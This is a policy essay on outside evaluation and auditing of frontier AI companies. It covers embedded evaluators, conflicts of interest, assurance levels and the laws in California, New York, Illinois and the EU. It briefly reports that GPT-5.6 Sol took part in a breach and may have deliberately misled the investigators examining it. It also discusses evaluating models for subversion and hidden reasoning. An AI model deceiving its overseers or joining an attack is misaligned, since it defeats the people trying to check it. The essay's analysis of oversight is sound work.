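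Scope matters because readers remember a conclusion better than the question it answered. Apollo Research will assess four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. These claims are worth testing, but Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, specific models and set periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relayed the information from TechCrunch. METR can set its own priorities at OpenAI, but in the first phase only within the company's largest reinforcement learning run. If something went wrong in a smaller run, METR could still publish an accurate and reassuring report about the large one, and a newspaper could summarize it as "METR finds no serious problems at OpenAI".

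Limits on access can have a similar effect within the agreed scope. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed to be free to talk to employees, and that none could read its internal Slack messages. She values interviews because employees tell assessors what they are missing. A manager who draws up a list of approved employees can choose helpful, well-informed people and still leave out an engineer who thinks a test was badly designed. Even a cooperative company shapes the evidence it prepares for a reviewer. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that, for its earlier work on Anthropic's February risk report, METR had an unredacted version of the text, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. That is far more than the public had, but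 most of it was what Anthropic's staff had written about their own work.

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach shows that an evaluator can depend on a company without taking its money. METR accepts no payment from AI companies, but according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), the investigation used about $400,000 in API credits, prepaid access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free. The work took six days instead of the planned two. The investigators had about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages to examine, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the reading. A version of that model had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the report, called the exercise a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI. The credits made the inquiry possible, and there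 is no sign that OpenAI asked for anything in return. But the company under investigation still supplied both the credits and the main tool, and could have chosen to provide less.

Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the [AI] labs" so that the labs will want to keep working with them, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. METR has ample funding and no fees to lose, so the testimony suggests that dependence on access is enough to create the pressure. SecureBio has a more specific reason to be agreeable, because Anthropic has said it will consider widening SecureBio's access and publication rights after the current review. Even scrupulous reviewers may think of that prospect when deciding how to word a doubtful passage.

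Finally, the developer can limit what an assessor publishes. The hard cases involve information that is both a trade secret and evidence of risk, and Reuters reported that these had caused disputes between companies and evaluators. OpenAI has agreed not to demand redactions from Apollo merely because a finding is unfavorable. But it may remove the evidence behind a finding, which makes the finding easy to dismiss. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way.

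Transluce faces a stricter restriction, since it can't publish any results about internal-only models, which the public knows least about. It will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody with influence over OpenAI will read them, but outsiders will have to trust the committee to act on them.

The assessors have negotiated the right to describe their own constraints, which partly protects against most of this. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls these "meta-transparency" rights an essential part of the agreement. If OpenAI declines to confirm something an employee said, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Transluce will publish what access it requested and what OpenAI declined. Readers can then discount the findings to reflect those limits. But an evaluator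 can't request a document it doesn't know exists, or report that it was withheld.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

All of this could be true and still make little difference in practice. Nobody has run an experiment on AI evaluators to find out, but economists have run one on pollution auditors, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013).

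The Indian state of Gujarat required many industrial plants to have a private auditor measure their emissions each year. The plants chose and paid the auditors themselves. Researchers working with the state's pollution regulator randomly divided 473 plants into two groups for two years. Plants in the control group kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the other 233 plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent technical staff then repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, the researchers also tied auditors' pay to their accuracy.

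Auditors under the old system reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter in the air. The repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants also polluted less, by about 0.21 standard deviations, presumably because they could no longer expect a clean report.

The Gujarat findings probably carry over to AI only in part. The Gujarat auditors sold a routine service and many of them were dishonest, whereas METR and Apollo have reputations to protect and say publicly what they couldn't check. It would be unfair to expect a gap like the one between 7% and 59%. Re-checking was also easier in Gujarat, where a second team could put a probe into the same chimney and compare the reading with a legal limit. Two honest teams measuring GPT-5.6 Sol could have reached very different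 results, depending on how they scored its cheating. And because the researchers changed selection, payment and checking together, the experiment doesn't show how much each change contributed. It still gives good reason to expect auditors to be more candid when a client can neither choose them nor withhold their pay, and when somebody else might repeat their work.

### Boeing, Enron and the nuclear inspectors

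The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long delegated part of its certification work to manufacturers. Engineers on Boeing's payroll checked designs against federal rules and approved many of them on the FAA's behalf. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, after a flight-control system that the FAA had not fully understood repeatedly pushed their noses down. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, cited in the House transportation committee's 2020 final report on the aircraft, 39% of the responding engineers with delegated powers said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% said they were worried about the consequences of reporting it. These engineers had legal authority and excellent access, more than any AI evaluator has today, but Boeing's managers controlled their careers. Congress later gave the FAA a say in whom Boeing appointed to these posts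 and set penalties for managers who interfered with the engineers.

Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, was a well-known, separate firm, but it also sold Enron other services. In 2000 it earned about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, argue that Andersen ignored signs of fraud to avoid upsetting a valuable client. After Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It banned auditors from selling most consulting services to companies they audit, required the lead partner on an audit to rotate off after five years, and made members of an audit team wait one year before taking top financial posts at the client. It also created a public board to inspect audit firms. The audited company still pays its auditor, but a committee of directors from outside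 management appoints it. By those standards, Accenture would have to choose between evaluating Anthropic and doing other business with it.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed resident inspectors at American nuclear plants since the late 1970s. They work at the plant every day and can go almost anywhere in it without warning. They are federal employees, and the NRC has traditionally moved them after a maximum of seven years so that they don't grow too close to the operator. The plants largely bear the cost, because the NRC recovers most of its budget through fees on the industry. But a plant owner can't refuse the fee, choose a more congenial inspector or end the inspections.

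METR's staff at Anthropic have daily access, as resident inspectors do, but Anthropic chose them and no law obliges it to keep them. A regulator can be financially independent of a company and still be too sympathetic to its problems, and even the NRC's arrangement has failed. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large cavity into the reactor's steel lid. The corrosion had gone on for years while the plant had resident inspectors. The NRC's inspector general later found that the agency had let the plant delay a shutdown for inspection, largely to spare its owner the cost.

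### The case for accepting the invitation

Supporters of embedded evaluation can accept most of these criticisms and still argue that the realistic alternative is much worse. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) uses the Hugging Face breach to make this argument. The behavior arose well before there was a final model, so an outsider testing only the final model could not have caught it. Some of the most serious risks may come from a company's internal use of a model months before release. Others depend on procedures that nobody can check from outside the company, such as whether monitoring covers every deployment and what staff do when it raises an alarm.

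Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, adds that government inspectors would struggle even with the legal power to enter a company, because safety staff would stop talking if officials joined their Slack channel. Evaluators already know these teams, understand their jargon and can tell a joke from a warning. He also prefers evaluators on principle, because he doesn't want political officials involved in the daily work of private companies.

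This is a strong argument for having private specialists inside the companies, but a weaker one for letting the companies choose them. Leicht accepts that familiarity makes evaluators less willing to oppose their hosts, and he considers this a much bigger problem while developers can decide whether to be evaluated. He proposes that the government require access and let private evaluators use it. That might weaken the rapport he values, because employees might be more careful around a METR researcher if they knew the researcher could telephone the White House. On balance that seems acceptable, since nuclear inspectors learn a good deal from people who know whom the inspectors work for.

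Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little, even with access, if evaluators lack resources or their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

### Who should choose, pay and hire the evaluators?

More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed the September letter on minimum conditions for embedding. The letter asks for several evaluators at each company, which would partly substitute for Gujarat's repeat measurements because a company will find it harder to get a convenient answer from three teams than from one. But the signatories couldn't make anyone comply, and the companies have so far complied selectively.

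Having the state assign evaluators would go further. In November a panel of experts convened by Governor Newsom recommended that California license auditors, revoke the licenses of those that lose their independence or expertise, and consider letting officials decide who evaluates whom. Assignment is the only common proposal that directly relieves the pressure Saurous described, since an evaluator would no longer depend on a developer's goodwill for its next job. It works best when there are many auditors to choose from, and AI has few. Leicht regards METR as the closest thing to an evaluator able to do the whole job, with Apollo "getting there". Choosing at random between two organizations will not achieve much, and assigning a less capable firm for the sake of fairness may produce an independent report that misses the problem. The developer would also still control scope, access and publication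 unless the law removed that control too.

Pooled funding keeps an evaluator's income from depending on any one client. Koivula and Tlaie propose a fund to which each leading company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million per company on the figures they used. The fund, run by an independent nonprofit, would select and pay the assessors and rotate any that had worked with a single company for a set period. For comparison, Anthropic's commitment alongside Accenture averages at least $200 million a year, so funding on this scale appears to be available. Siegel-Singh also favors a pool, but with governments contributing.

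Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, should convene the founding members and provide the first money for the pool. If contributions remained voluntary, companies that disliked a series of harsh reports could jointly cut their contributions. A compulsory levy like the NRC's would prevent this, but it wouldn't give evaluators access to the systems they need to test.

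Cooling-off periods address individual assessors' conflicts of interest. An assessor may hope to work for the company next year, or may have left it recently and still hold shares that are hard to sell. OpenAI's November protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. But a long ban would exclude the engineers who know best where a company's problems are likely to be.

California's AB 1405, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's bill for a public register of AI auditors, would turn several of these ideas into rules. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) analyzed the April 2025 version, under which an auditor could not take a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it, or audit a company that had employed the auditor in the previous 12 months. An auditor could have no financial interest in the company apart from the audit fee, and could not knowingly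 misrepresent anything material in a report. The state would take complaints about misconduct, and auditors could not retaliate against employees who reported it to the authorities.

These provisions would bar an assessor who owned shares in a developer. They might also bar Accenture, depending on whether a joint business group counts as a financial interest. But they let the company choose its auditor and expressly permit it to pay that auditor, the two features of the old system that the Gujarat experiment removed first. The auditor would deliver the report to the company, with no duty to publish it, and could disclose confidential information only with the company's written consent or in listed circumstances such as a subpoena or an official inquiry. METR already has more freedom to publish from its work at Anthropic than this version of the bill would have guaranteed.

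The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, opposed the bill, arguing that AI auditing lacked standards, a framework for professional conduct and sufficient resources. That was a reasonable description of the field in 2025, although a register with conduct rules is one way to start supplying what was missing. A more serious limitation was that the bill's independence rules covered only audits that a state statute requires, and no statute required one when the committee wrote its analysis. The rules would therefore not apply to an evaluator working at a developer's invitation.

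## What does a rigorous outside audit add, and where does it stop?

Even an evaluator the developer can't choose or pay might examine too little to reach a useful conclusion. A January 2026 proposal by Brundage and colleagues tries to define an adequate examination: which parts of a company auditors should look at, what access they need, and how much confidence each kind of audit deserves.

The proposal appeared alongside the launch of AVERI, the institute that Miles Brundage directs. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes the institute as a think tank that plans some pilot audits but does not intend to become an audit firm. It started with seven people, and no single donor supplies most of its money. Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, who could expect to do much of the auditing, wrote the proposal with many others. They know the practical obstacles well, but they also have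 an interest in companies and governments wanting more audits.

### What the auditors would examine

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to judge the whole company, because a true finding about one part can mislead people about the rest, which they call an abstraction error. A developer usually has many versions of its models, including research models that only its staff use and versions with different safeguards for particular customers. The public product may be the safest of them. It may also be well protected while the servers that store the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) are not. Anyone who copied the weights could run the model without the filters that an auditor had tested, and thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two frontier developers.

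The auditors would therefore examine the models and the software around them, the company's computing hardware, and how the company makes decisions. Records of chip use can reveal an unannounced training run or internal deployment. Auditors also need to know who wrote a safety document, and under what pressure, before they decide how far to trust it. They would cover the risks of deliberate misuse, unintended behavior, theft or tampering, and harms that develop through use, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

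In the deepest audits, auditors could inspect the model's weights, its training data, versions of it without safeguards, incident reports and meeting notes, and interview anyone relevant. To protect secrets, they might work on company laptops or premises and divide the most sensitive material among different people. Companies negotiating a merger already do something similar when a separate team reads confidential files but stays out of commercial decisions. The auditors would compare their findings with the company's own policies, the law and industry best practice.

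A wider scope also makes an audit's findings less exact. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher who co-wrote the proposal, told NPR that moving from a model to a whole system, and then to several agents, adds sources of variation to the result. "It's a mess," she said. An audit of a whole company covers more of the risk than a test score does, but it depends much more on the auditors' judgment.

### Four levels of assurance

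Brundage and colleagues grade audits largely by how much the auditors have to take on trust.

| Level | Scope | Access | Duration | Confidence it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | One AI system and the decisions about it | Queries to several versions, with filters on and off; a few internal documents | A few weeks to a few months | Limited: no glaring problems, if the company's statements are true |
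| AAL-2 | One or more systems and the company's wider practices | Partial view of the models' workings; samples of logs; decision records; interviews in several departments | Months at least | Moderate: mostly direct evidence, but only about the areas sampled |
| AAL-3 | Potentially everything the company does | Full access to models, training data and relevant internal communications | Several years, with continuous monitoring | High: would catch most concealment |
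| AAL-4 | Everything, down to the chips and buildings | Tamper-evident records; unannounced inspections; several separately chosen teams | Continuous | Very high: should hold even if the company is trying to deceive the auditors |

An AAL-1 audit would cost an estimated $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, though these estimates are very uncertain. The top two levels might cost several million dollars a year.

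The paper recommended AAL-1, the highest level of existing practice in January, as a minimum for all frontier AI. It proposed AAL-2 as the next goal for the leading developers and considered it feasible by mid-2026. AAL-3 looked very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, although the paper suggested that early investment might make both ready during 2027.

METR's arrangement at Anthropic has since gone further than any that Brundage and colleagues were able to assess. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, METR's six researchers received company laptops and office space, and Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. That seems to provide most of the access that AAL-2 requires. Brundage and colleagues also suggest embedding auditors this way as one method of continuous monitoring at AAL-3. But METR can't see the models' architecture,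 whereas an AAL-3 auditor could examine anything. The level also depends on what the auditors do with their access, since at AAL-2 they have to base their conclusions mainly on evidence they gathered themselves. The best practice in late 2026, found at one company, is probably close to AAL-2.

### One claim under different audits

Suppose a developer's safety framework allows the release of a model with dangerous biological knowledge only if skilled attackers can't find a reusable way around the model's filters in 100 hours. The developer announces that its safeguards meet this threshold.

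AAL-1 auditors might have three weeks. They would query several versions of the model, switch off the filters to see what they had been blocking, and try their own attacks. The company would give them an overview of its safeguards, a written statement that its testers had used the full 100 hours, and an interview with a manager about who approves releases. If they found nothing wrong, they could report that three weeks of testing had produced no reusable bypass and that the documents were consistent with the company's account. They couldn't say whether the company's testers had worked for 100 hours, or whether customers were getting the same filters the auditors had tested.

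AAL-2 auditors would have months to check the written statement. In the testing logs, they might find that the attackers had stopped after 60 hours, or that the company had left out an earlier round in which the attackers succeeded. The auditors would repeat some of the tests and remove the safeguards one at a time to measure each one's contribution. They would also compare a statistical fingerprint of the model they had tested with one taken from the public product. Release records and interviews would show whether the person who approved the release had seen the results. If they found no problems, the auditors could say that they had reproduced the company's findings and that the company had followed its own release rule. They would still be assuming that the logs they sampled were typical and that nobody had hidden others.

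One large customer might have a version with looser filters that the sample missed. AAL-3 auditors would see every major deployment, so they should find it unless the company had tampered with the monitoring itself. But their verdict, like the others, would depend on the 100-hour figure, which the company chose.

### A clean audit against a weak standard

The same developer could write "ten hours" in its framework and still pass the most rigorous audit. In a milder case, Anthropic narrowed its CB-2 threshold for biological weapons before it decided that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed it. Auditors who checked that decision only against Anthropic's framework would have had to apply the narrower wording.

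Advocates of auditing reply that auditors should also judge companies against the law and industry practice, and should say when a company's own threshold is too lenient. This helps only if those standards are stronger than the company's own. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that existing rules contain few substantive standards and generally require developers only to have some kind of safety policy. They leave the details of a better standard to others.

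AVERI is working on a different kind of standard. Brundage calls AEF-1, which AVERI staff helped to write, an early "bronze standard" and wants a more detailed "gold standard" to follow. He says it would settle, for example, when companies should tell auditors about training and whether auditors should work on company laptops. Those rules would make audits better and easier to compare, but they wouldn't specify how many hours of attack a filter should withstand.

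When a strict standard uses a score to decide whether a company passes, the company has a reason to improve the score whether or not the model becomes safer. Official standards can also take years to change, while models change within months. Brundage and colleagues would keep the general goals fixed and let the methods change, under an independent body that sets standards for auditors and inspects their work. Their main precedent is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after Enron's collapse. As a private nonprofit, the board can pay better than the government, which approves its standards.

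### From regulatory markets to SB 813

In an older proposal, the government chooses the threshold. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar who now advises AVERI, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, call it a regulatory market. The government sets a required outcome, such as a limit on the risk that a model helps someone cause mass casualties. It then licenses private regulators that can show they have a good method of achieving that outcome. Developers must hire a licensed regulator but can choose which one, so the regulators compete to find cheaper and better methods. The government supervises the regulators and withdraws the license of any that fails to achieve the outcome.

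This approach spares officials from designing tests for a technology that changes every few months, but it risks regulators competing for clients by being lenient. A government can discourage leniency if it can see the results, as the researchers in Gujarat could when they remeasured the smoke from a chimney. It can't do so as easily when the result is a catastrophe that might happen once in a thousand years of lax oversight. It would have to judge the regulators by their methods, which takes some of the expertise it hoped to buy from them. Having a second team repeat an audit with the same access, as Brundage and colleagues suggest for auditors, would be a partial answer.

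A California bill began fairly close to this idea and ended up much weaker. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describes the successive versions. In an early one, the attorney general would have approved private bodies for three years at a time to certify AI models and to withdraw certificates from models that no longer met their requirements. If a model injured someone while certified, its developer would have had a defense against liability. Legislators first weakened this defense to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to rebut, and then removed it.

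The final version became law on September 9, 2026. It uses the name independent verification organization (IVO) for an auditor that the state has recognized as having expertise in assessing AI risks, and its requirements fall on three groups:

- California's Government Operations Agency must, by January 1, 2028, develop the application requirements and criteria for IVOs, and procedures for suspending or ending their status. It must publish the requirements and criteria. It must also convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and report their findings to the legislature.
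- Organizations that want to become IVOs must demonstrate their competence and describe the methods they propose to use. They may charge the companies they assess a market rate, but the fee can't depend on the result.
- Once the agency has designated them, IVOs must report every year on their methods and on changes in funding or governance that bear on their independence. The first report comes no sooner than 12 months after designation.

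The law expressly does not require anyone to hire an IVO or undergo an audit to develop, deploy or operate an AI system in California. If an AI system harms someone, a court can consider that an audit took place under one of the law's standards, but the audit doesn't decide the case.

California's SB 813 therefore keeps the state-approved verifiers but drops the requirement to hire one, and it doesn't set an acceptable level of risk. It also narrows the definition of an audit, which in an earlier draft referred to whether a model met minimum safety requirements and now refers to a company's internal controls for complying with state law. If the agency uses all the time it is allowed, the first annual reports won't arrive before 2029. Supporters can fairly argue that a legislature needs a list of competent auditors before it can require anyone to use them, and other proposals, including the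 FRONTIER Act, also rely on licensed verifiers. Until audits are required, SB 813 will have little effect on companies beyond giving the careful ones a better credential.

### Findings that age and evidence nobody requested

Even a good standard applies to systems that keep changing. An AAL-2 audit takes months, and developers release major models so often that the auditors might finish just as customers move to a newer one. Smaller changes can matter as much, such as when an engineer relaxes a filter or connects the model to a new tool without altering the model itself. Brundage and colleagues accept that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days.

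They propose checking each thing about as often as it changes. Auditors would examine governance once or twice a year, look again after each release or serious incident, and use software to monitor the public product continuously. This should work well for changes that software can detect, but it's less convincing for gradual changes in behavior. There is also no agreement yet on how large a change should trigger a new audit. In the meantime, auditors will depend a good deal on the company to tell them when something important has changed.

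Auditors also have to know what to request. Someone could copy a model's weights onto a USB stick or switch off one safeguard and leave little sign of it in the documents the company hands over. Financial auditing is a discouraging precedent, because auditors have often missed deliberate fraud, as they did at the German payments company Wirecard before it collapsed.

The most promising reply is to account for the company's computing power. Suppose a company's chips could have done 100 units of work in a quarter, and auditors can match 95 of them to known training runs and products. Any secret training run must fit into the remaining five units, which may be too few for a frontier model. Auditors would need records that the company can't falsify, and Brundage and colleagues want more research on cryptographic proofs that a training run happened as described. But this method wouldn't detect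 a disabled filter, because turning off a filter takes hardly any computing power.

For omissions like that, they suggest rewarding employees who reveal what a company has hidden. They also say that auditors should draw an unfavorable conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason, but that can't help with a document nobody knew to request. Employees could mention the document, but they may be reluctant to. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, and CNBC reported that two of them believed it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this and said that the three had broken its rules on sensitive information. Whichever account is right, auditors will learn less from interviews if employees believe Balesni's.

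### When the company doesn't like the result

An auditor can't stop a release, even if the audit report is damning. Under the proposal, the full report goes to the company's board and senior executives, and sometimes to a regulator. Directors could read that the filters had failed and still approve the release. The public might get only a summary, with the auditor's confirmation that it is fair.

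Advocates reply that a bad audit should cost the company money. Insurers and large customers might penalize the company, and governments could refuse to buy AI for hospitals or defense from a company that had not passed an audit at a specified level. Such pressure has worked in other industries, but it works only on companies that need those customers. Brundage and colleagues point out that some developers, such as Safe Superintelligence, may not be trying to sell anything yet, and that others may see a short-term advantage in cutting corners. They are therefore open to requiring audits by law.

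Requiring a company to have an audit is still much weaker than requiring it to pass one before release. Brundage thinks government approval before deployment will rarely if ever be the right approach for AI. That view is defensible for most products, since a mistaken refusal would also do harm and companies can correct many faults after release. It is harder to defend if auditors have found that a model would help novices make a biological weapon.

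### Are there enough auditors?

Few people can do this work. In January, Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialist nonprofits and government institutes together had only a few hundred full-time employees working on frontier AI. METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research 15 to 20. The UK AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and CAISI had substantially less.

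Those numbers have probably grown, but embedded work takes a large share of the staff. The six researchers METR sent to Anthropic would have been between an eighth and more than a quarter of METR's January staff, and the six Apollo sent to OpenAI would have been between 30% and 40% of Apollo's. If METR sent six people to each of the six companies that signed the White House accord, it would need 36, which might have been its entire January staff.

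Money is less scarce than researchers, at least for METR. In October 2024 the research institute RAND (2024) announced that a philanthropic fund had committed about $38 million to a joint project in which RAND and METR would test frontier models. In August 2026 METR reported funding commitments of around $71 million for itself alone, nearly twice as much. That would pay for about 70 AAL-2 audits at the lowest price that Brundage and colleagues give. But Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that Beth Barnes, METR's founder and chief executive, has said it is struggling to hire enough researchers. Other evaluators may well be short of both money and researchers. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown, told CNBC that the field needs "a viable business model", which donations to one prominent nonprofit don't provide.

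Nobody can say exactly how many organizations are qualified, because there is no accreditation for them yet. The AI Evaluator Forum had eight founding members in December 2025, but one was AVERI and several others specialize in a single kind of risk or method. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* lists Accenture, SecureBio, Faculty and Hugging Face as the other evaluators Anthropic has contacted. Faculty is part of Accenture, and SecureBio's work is specialized, so auditing a whole company would probably require a team of several organizations unless METR or Apollo took it on.

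Governments are asking for more evaluation. On September 21 the leaders of Finland and Norway launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". According to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026), its first signatories were the leaders of 21 countries and the president of the European Commission. They want mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation. According to CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards*, they want the evaluators to be qualified and to have enough access to assess the risks. The signatories also want countries in every region to have access to trusted evaluation, and they ask UN members to consider an institution that would set standards and make verification possible.

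The statement is not binding. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) noted that the United States, China, Britain and France were not on the list. France later joined five other countries and ten AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, in a declaration published on November 10 (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). The companies agreed to allow some independent testing. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reported that Google and Meta had not signed and that it was unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

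Brundage and colleagues admit evaluators couldn't meet universal demand for the highest levels of audit, but they think broad coverage is achievable at the lower levels. A lead auditor could hire specialists from accounting firms, security companies and universities, and an accreditation program could train newcomers. They would also give careful auditors some legal protection. Audit firms are tiny compared with frontier developers, and they may turn down the riskiest systems if they fear a company will sue when its share price falls after a critical report.

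All this would take time, and Brundage worries about auditors "churning out zillions of low-grade audits" to meet unrealistic deadlines. Requiring audits by law would bring money and people into the field. But if the requirement took effect before enough people knew how to do the work, companies would mostly buy quick AAL-1 audits, in which auditors take the company's word for much of what they report.

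## Which outside requirements bind developers today?

A company can withdraw a voluntary safety commitment, which is the main reason many advocates of assurance want laws. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety framework it first published in 2023, included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped the pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

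Anthropic defended the change mainly by arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It added that evaluations often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that no company could achieve some of the strictest safeguards by itself. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

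This is a reasonable argument, but it also supports binding rules. Pausing puts a company at the greatest disadvantage when competitors are close behind, so a promise to pause that lapses in that situation gives outsiders little assurance. A law that also applied to competitors would remove much of the disadvantage Anthropic feared, at least among the companies it covered.

In the opening findings of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, legislators acknowledge that the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, but conclude that some developers' disclosures were too inconsistent or incomplete to protect the public.

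### The law in December 2026

One European law and three American state laws now set duties for frontier developers. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) gives laboratory staff a summary of the European and Californian rules. The New York and Illinois laws closely follow California's.

| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
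|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing used to train the model | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Revenue threshold for the fullest duties | None | Over $500 million a year | Over $500 million a year | Over $500 million a year |
| Start | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Registration January 1, 2027; framework and audits January 1, 2028 |
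| Duty to publish a framework | Full text goes to the AI Office; public summary where needed | Yes | Yes, in detail | Yes, from 2028 |
| Duty to follow it | Yes, for companies that sign the Code | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 |
| Duty of outside assessment | Independent evaluators for new models, with exceptions | None | None | Annual independent audit |

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. The Code of Practice, which is optional, describes a way of doing so that the European Commission accepts. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter. Meta declined, so it has to show the Commission in another way that it complies with the Act. Companies that don't sign can expect more requests for information and model access, because the AI Office will know less about how they work.

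The American laws have two tiers. Any company that trains a model above the computing threshold must report critical safety incidents and publish a short report with each release, covering matters such as the model's intended uses. Only companies that also exceed the revenue threshold have to publish a framework. It must cover ten topics, including how the company sets its danger thresholds, protects unreleased model weights and manages the risks of using models internally.

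Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, large developers must register with the state from January 1, 2027, and must have a framework and an audit starting a year later. Some news reports give 2027 as the start of the law, which is only partly right.

New York opened its registration portal on November 10, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), and launched a research center at Binghamton University that will evaluate advanced systems and help officials review companies' frameworks. DIGIT, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, will administer the law. The attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on November 17, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. It won't be clear how closely these bodies will read the frameworks until companies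 have filed some.

### Publishing, keeping promises and meeting a standard

These laws contain rules of very different strength. Take the developer whose framework requires its filters to withstand 100 hours of attack before a release. A law could do any of the following:

- Require the company to publish what it does. It would have to disclose the 100-hour test, but could ignore the test when a deadline approached.
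- Require the company to do what it has published. It would break the law if its testers stopped after 60 hours.
- Require the company to meet a standard set by somebody else. A regulator would choose the 100 hours, and the company couldn't reduce them to ten.

California, New York and Illinois require large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. Before 2026, a company that ignored its own framework risked embarrassment and perhaps a claim that it had misled somebody, but now it also risks a civil penalty.

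But the company still writes the framework. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) explains that the bill sets no standards for these disclosures and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. One of the ten topics is the use of third parties to assess risks. A developer that rarely used them could apparently satisfy the law by saying so.

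The company can also rewrite the framework. All three states allow a large developer to make a material change if it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days. Read literally, this means the developer could cut its 100 hours to ten, release the model and publish the justification a few weeks later. SB 53 had been in force for nearly two months when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, and the law did not prevent this. The pledge was in the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic treats as voluntary and keeps separate from its compliance framework for the California law. Even if the pledge had been in the compliance framework, Anthropic could have removed it by publishing its reasons, as it did when it dropped the pledge.

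People may also disagree about which changes are material, as Anthropic's two descriptions of its new CB-2 wording suggest. A company that believed it was only clarifying its framework might see no need to justify the change.

The states do impose some standards that companies can't rewrite. They specify what a transparency report must contain and how quickly a company must report an incident. They also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. That prohibition helps ensure that a company's statements are true, but it does little to ensure that its safety measures are adequate.

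New York came closer than California to setting a standard for the models themselves. The bill its legislature passed in 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final text, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026, omits that rule. It requires a company's framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each topic, while California's law requires a description of how the company approaches it. New York's law also lets DIGIT make rules to implement it and consider further reporting and publication requirements. DIGIT could use that power to make companies explain their 100 hours more fully, but it is less clear that it could require them to use 200.

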